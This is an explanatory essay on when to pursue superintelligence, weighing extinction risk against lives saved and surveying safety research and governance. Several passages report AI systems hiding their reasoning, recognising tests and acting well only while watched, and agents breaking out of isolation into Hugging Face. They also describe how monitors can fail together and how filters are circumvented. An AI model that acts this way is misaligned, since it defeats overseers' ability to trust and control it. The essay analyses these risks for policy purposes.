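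That advice depends on the assumption that safety research speeds up at the end. The evidence for this is mixed. Studying a real system should help, but the strongest AI models of 2026 have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people studying them. The model behind the advice also treats a finished but unused system as harmless, though developers could lose control of it during the pause.

Giving even modest weight to future generations greatly lengthens the delay. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated Bostrom's simple model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. The delay rose from eight months to 11 years, even with the death rate of 2.5%, and their life expectancy was still about 1,000 years. Bostrom replied to critics there that he was working out what one moral view implies, not arguing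 that it is the right view overall.

### How much risk is a longer life worth?

Jones (2023), an economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times average annual consumption per person. As people get richer, the value of their lives rises, so at some point they have too much to lose and should stop using AI.

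How long people should use AI before stopping depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, without limit. They should then use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use AI at all at either value of γ.

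Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk and also lets AI lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
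| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Extra wealth adds little to a rich person's well-being, but a second century of life can be as good as the first. Extinction also takes away years of life, so longer lives directly offset that loss.

Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so with a 1% death rate, a life is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of present well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves an expected 50, the same as without AI. Faster growth adds the last few percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that the tolerable risk falls as people become more averse to risk and rises with the growth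 that AI brings.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make larger risks acceptable. With very little discounting, the acceptable risk exceeds 90% if AI halves the death rate, because so many future people would also live longer. This result differs from that of *Astronomical Waste* because the two works compare different choices. In Jones's model, refusing AI means never getting the longer lives. If people could get them later and more safely, concern for future generations would favour waiting.

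Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause. Its original results contained a coding error, and the corrected results show that some pause is best in certain cases. So a 25% risk might be acceptable if taking it were the only way to double human lifespans, but unacceptable if a few years' work could reduce it.

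### Nobody agreed to the operation

A company that launches superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had said no, whereas a surgeon needs the patient's consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of human extinction in return for living to 1,000. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

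A supporter of speed could answer that people who are dying haven't agreed to a delay either. This is a reason to count their interests, but it doesn't give a company the right to risk everyone else's lives. People also have very different amounts to gain from speed. The average chance of dying in a given year is 0.75%, but it is about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old and about 2% for a 70-year-old in a rich country. If each considered only their own survival, the younger person would want a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points, while the older person would want a cut of 2 points.

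The people making the decision may also be unusually willing to gamble. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Company leaders who stand to gain wealth or fame have a further reason to hurry.

### Guesswork and wasted delays

Nobody knows the risk of extinction from AI, or how quickly research could lower it. Jones says the yearly risks in his first model are "completely made up", yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. When deciding whether to delay AI, it is more useful to estimate how much safer it would become in the next year. Researchers can investigate this more easily than the total risk because they can check whether they have fixed particular problems, but they would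 still have to guess how much those fixes lower the risk.

Uncertainty is also a reason to let the launch date depend on the evidence instead of fixing it in advance. Bostrom models this with safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. Developers who launch after repeated passes and wait after failures do better than they would with any fixed pause. The gain is small, at most about 4%, because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

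A delay may also cause deaths without making anything safer, if safety research stops along with everything else or development moves to a country with weaker rules. Bostrom adds that computing power could build up during a pause and cause a more sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. If a one-year pause has a one-in-three chance of working, then to break even it has to lower the risk by 2.25 percentage points when it does work.

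Even during a well-run pause, people would continue to die from disease, and existing AI systems would still pose a danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates this danger from the danger of developing AI further. An extra month of safety research is worthwhile only if it removes more future danger than the world faces during that month.

### Could narrower AI deliver the cures?

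If less powerful AI could produce most of the same cures, people could have the benefits and still take their time with superintelligence. A comment in *the costs of caution*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that caution with large language models need not slow other kinds of medical AI.

Specialised systems such as AlphaFold have done useful work without being able to run a company or improve themselves. But apparently no AI-designed drug has been approved yet, so there is evidence that narrow AI can help with individual steps of drug development, but not that it can deliver many cures.

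General-purpose models now do much of this work, including protein design, which weakens the case for relying on specialised systems alone. Doctors and scientists could keep using the general models they already have if more powerful ones were paused, so the case for a pause is no weaker.

A pause of that kind would probably do little to delay drugs already in development, because most of their remaining development time will go to human trials and regulatory review. More capable AI could help more with drugs nobody has thought of yet, particularly those with effects so large that small trials would be enough.

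Ageing is the hardest problem for narrower AI. The 1,400-year lifespan Bostrom describes depends on overcoming it, as would any doubling of life expectancy. Existing tools may cure some cancers and genetic diseases, but researchers have no proven way to slow human ageing, and nobody knows whether finding one requires superintelligence. If it doesn't, the case for haste is much weaker. In Bostrom's example, if treatments cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence might lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now.

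Narrower AI could reduce the number of lives lost by delaying superintelligence, even if it prevented only some of the same deaths. If existing and specialised models could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, and just as soon, a one-year delay to superintelligence would lead to the deaths of 0.38% of people instead of 0.75%. Nobody has measured what share these models would actually prevent.

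Narrow AI can also be dangerous. Another commenter in *the costs of caution* warns that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilisation. Such a model would be much less likely than a superintelligence to escape human control, but a person could still use it to design a disease. The danger depends on what a system can do, so a model that reads tumour scans or matches patients to trials is much safer than one that designs viruses.

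## What would have to be in place for fast progress to be safe

Delaying AI is worth the lives lost to the delay only if people use the time to make AI safer. If they did that work before progress sped up, they might not need a long delay. Researchers and governments have proposed many safety measures, but by late 2026 most were unfinished or hadn't been started.

### AI that does what its developers intend

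An AI system that does research has to follow its developers' intentions even when nobody is checking, and the developers need good evidence that it will. They have mostly relied on how a model behaves in tests and on the reasoning it writes out as it works. Both kinds of evidence are getting weaker. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

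Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide better evidence. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of how models work, but it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives a list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one moment and describes it in words. The second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate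 reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the original information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a fluent explanation can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post, argues more broadly that interpretability may have problems just as fundamental as those of behavioural tests. Its author once hoped, as many people do, that a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour but not its thoughts, so that looking inside would show whether it was deceptive.

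Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is more credible because Anthropic would benefit from claiming otherwise.

Several imperfect monitors might be enough if they failed in different ways. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, independently of one another, one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same well-disguised 10%, the second and third monitors add nothing. Developers can catch some failures, as OpenAI did before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can't yet show that a model has no serious failures left.

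### Three priorities for governments

Even good safety tools help only if companies use them and somebody can stop a company that doesn't. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments get a clear view of automated AI research, develop ways to steer and limit it, and prepare society for the results.

Governments need to see how AI research is progressing inside companies because companies use new AI systems internally first, so research could speed up a great deal before outsiders notice. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this research or don't specify what to report. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how much they spend on people, experiments and automated researchers. The spending figures would help economists estimate r, which determines whether automated research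 keeps accelerating.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside experts could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily and redacted much of the most informative evidence.

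To limit an intelligence explosion, a government could let a company expand automated research only if the company has working monitors, or it could cap how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period. Data centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs, and companies could run risky systems on networks with no outside connection. That separation has to work in practice, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were each supposed to be isolated.

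Chan and colleagues warn that a government might also abuse these powers by slowing every company except its favourite. Steering research with incentives carries less of that danger. Governments could offer prizes, computing time or advance commitments to buy a product to direct AI towards safety research or treatments for neglected diseases.

Preparing society includes making emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. Chan and colleagues also want officials to use AI to respond faster, with safeguards that keep government AI within the law. Citizens and independent groups would need capable AI of their own to detect and challenge abuses.

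Visibility seems the most urgent of the three priorities. It costs little compared with the others, and without it governments wouldn't know when to impose limits or activate emergency plans.

### Why governments need to agree on triggers in advance

Under Chan and colleagues' 17-month forecast, a government might have little time to respond. Outsiders would get their first clear sign of acceleration when the second doubling of software efficiency took less time than the first, about eight months after full automation.

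If a legislature then needed a year to pass a law and bring it into force, the law would take effect in month 20. AI software would have been improving ten times as fast since month 17. A government that already had the law and needed only a month to activate it could act in month 9. By then, software would be about five times as efficient as at the start, but progress would still be less than twice as fast.

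A year is an optimistic estimate of how long a law takes to pass and come into force. California took about nine months to pass its 2025 law on advanced AI, which came into force three months later. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

The hard part is choosing a trigger. A law might take effect when AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace. METR's estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so whether a law based on them alone took effect would have depended on which analysis it used.

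Graduated triggers would make such errors less harmful. Weak evidence of acceleration could lead only to more reporting and an outside inspection. Strong evidence, combined with a failed safety test, could bar a company from expanding its automated research until it fixed the problem. The law would also have to specify who makes the decision and when the limits end, or a temporary measure could last indefinitely.

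### Building defences before the dangers arrive

Governments can also influence which technologies come first. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that counter dangers from nature or other technologies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promoted a related idea, defensive acceleration, in 2023. It relies mainly on building defences and less on persuading people to stop developing dangerous technologies.

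Preparation could make an engineered virus easier to contain. Suppose infections start from one person and double every week until people act. With no preparation, doctors notice the outbreak at 10,000 infections, and a vaccine takes 326 days, the time from publication of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence to Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut that to 100 days. Routine genetic testing of sewage might reveal the outbreak at 1,000 infections, and stockpiled masks and better air filtering might then halve the speed of spread.

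| What is ready before the outbreak | People infected when the vaccine is authorised |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nearly everyone |
| Vaccine within 100 days | 200 million |
| Same vaccine, plus detection at 1,000 infections | 20 million |
| Same vaccine and detection, plus masks and air filtering that halve the speed of spread | 140,000 |

The model is crude, but it shows how much each defence adds to the others. Making and delivering doses also takes time, which makes masks and filters matter even more. If it takes another 100 days, the virus in the third row still infects nearly everyone, while the one in the last row infects about 20 million people. More vaccine factories would shorten that delay, but they have to be built before the outbreak.

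The world is far from meeting these conditions. Chan and colleagues recommend more money for medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats, but in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

A common objection is that nobody can reliably separate protective technologies from dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for AI models that understand biology, because the knowledge that helps design a vaccine can also help design a virus, but it is a much smaller problem for masks, sewage testing and vaccine factories.

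### Staged access to dangerous abilities

Defenders could also gain time if developers released dangerous abilities in stages. Only the developer and government testers would have access at first. Software companies could then use the AI to find and fix their own security flaws, and vaccine laboratories could use it to prepare treatments. Everyone else would get the ability later, or get a version of the model without it.

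OpenAI tried a simple form of this with GPT-2, an early language model. It released the smallest version in February 2019 and the largest in November, partly to give people time to study possible misuse. By August, two graduate students had built their own copy of the largest version.

Competitors limit how long staged access can last. Openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which is enough time to fix many software flaws but not to build a vaccine factory. Staged access can therefore do more for computer security than for biosecurity, unless the makers of open models also hold back dangerous abilities.

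Companies that keep their models on their own computers can use filters to block dangerous requests. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target, with an automated system that it tested on its biological weapons filters. This is progress, although Anthropic both set the test and judged the result.

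Filters offer little protection once anyone can download a model, because users can remove them. Developers would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself, which researchers call unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone with the model might be able to recover it.

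Even for closed models, someone has to decide who counts as a trustworthy defender. Large companies and rich countries will find it easier to qualify than a small hospital or a laboratory in a poor country, though the hospital and the laboratory may need protection just as much.

### Problems that can wait for better AI

A government can't prepare for everything, so it helps to know which problems people could leave to more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that safe superintelligence could solve some problems, but they argue that others will arise before it exists. They therefore reject the common view that people only need to make superintelligence safe and can then ask it to solve everything else.

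Some opportunities will also have passed by then. New institutions take time to build, and early decisions set precedents that are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also borrow the idea of a "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules before they know their own position. If two countries are equally likely to lead in AI, each might agree to share power, because a guaranteed half is safer than an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree.

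People should also act early on anything that affects when superintelligent help arrives, how good it is and who can use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for governments to use advanced AI, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. Their reasons lead to roughly this division:

| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
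| Defences against engineered diseases | No | The danger may come first, and factories take years to build |
| Agreements to share power | No | They are easier to reach before anyone has a clear lead |
| Rights of AI systems that may have feelings | Partly | Early laws set precedents, but later AI could help with the details |
| Property claims in space | Partly | Whoever gets there first may refuse to accept new rules |
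| Limits on waste heat from industry | Mostly | The problem arises only after years of rapid industrial growth |

If AI can soon do a year's analysis in an afternoon, early work on problems that require only thought could be wasted, which is a good reason to postpone them. That reason doesn't apply to a treaty that needs the consent of rivals or a building that takes three years to finish.

### Slowing down, pausing or going ahead

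This preparation takes time, and people disagree about how to get that time. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

A slowdown would let companies keep improving AI but limit how quickly they do it. The main problem is that rivals may overtake a company that slows down alone. If the leader is four months ahead and halves its speed, a rival at full speed catches up in eight months. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. This is a strong objection to relying on one company's restraint, and it also supports a limit that applies to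 all of them.

A pause would stop companies from training more powerful models until they met agreed conditions. Its supporters have to explain how anyone would know that rivals had stopped. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that isolated, voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem.

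Inspectors could probably find the largest training runs, because they need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. But the same chips can serve customers or run automated researchers, and it is hard to tell which from outside the building. Better algorithms would also make a long pause much harder to verify than a short one, unless the agreement covers research on algorithms too. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification now, because any future agreement would depend on it.

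A slowdown or a pause could also delay cures. Letting people keep using existing models would reduce the delay, particularly for drugs already in human trials.

Going ahead with safeguards avoids most of the delay and lets developers learn from working systems. This approach is close to current American policy. According to The Brussels Times, President Trump brought together technology executives in September to sign an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation. But the safeguards have to work, and the companies that test them are under pressure to release their products. An intelligence explosion would also leave less time for each test.

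Going ahead with safeguards and pausing overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. A company that promises to stop whenever a safety test fails could have to pause at any time. The harder questions are who decides that a test has failed and whether competitors must stop too. Until there is a way to verify a joint stop, governments can at least ensure that these decisions aren't left to the company running the test.

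### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Governments took a step towards common rules on 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

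The developers who signed promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This is useful because automated AI research takes place inside companies. The developers also agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The commitments are weaker where they would burden companies most. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that there are no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the agreement lacks enforcement power. That criticism is fair, because a company could install an off switch and never be required to use it. Macron has since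 argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market, which would give them a much stronger reason to comply.

The second step came on 23 November at a summit in Barbados, where Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to take part. He wants governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

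A year would be very quick for a global agreement, given that the 1963 nuclear test ban took almost five. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to push the plan forward. Above all, the framework needs the United States and China. Guterres says the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies.

Smaller countries have one option that doesn't depend on a treaty. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that buyers should insist on being able to cut off a model in an emergency. That could protect a country from an AI system it had bought, but it couldn't stop research in another country's data centres.

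### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he published an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), in which he wrote that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

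Safety staff who leave AI companies could make those companies take the warnings more seriously and give outside organisations people who know how the models work. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. But the people who leave would probably be those most likely to object to a dangerous model before outsiders knew about it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and outside evaluators usually see much less than employees do. The case for leaving would be stronger if companies had to give independent inspectors the same access as their own safety staff.
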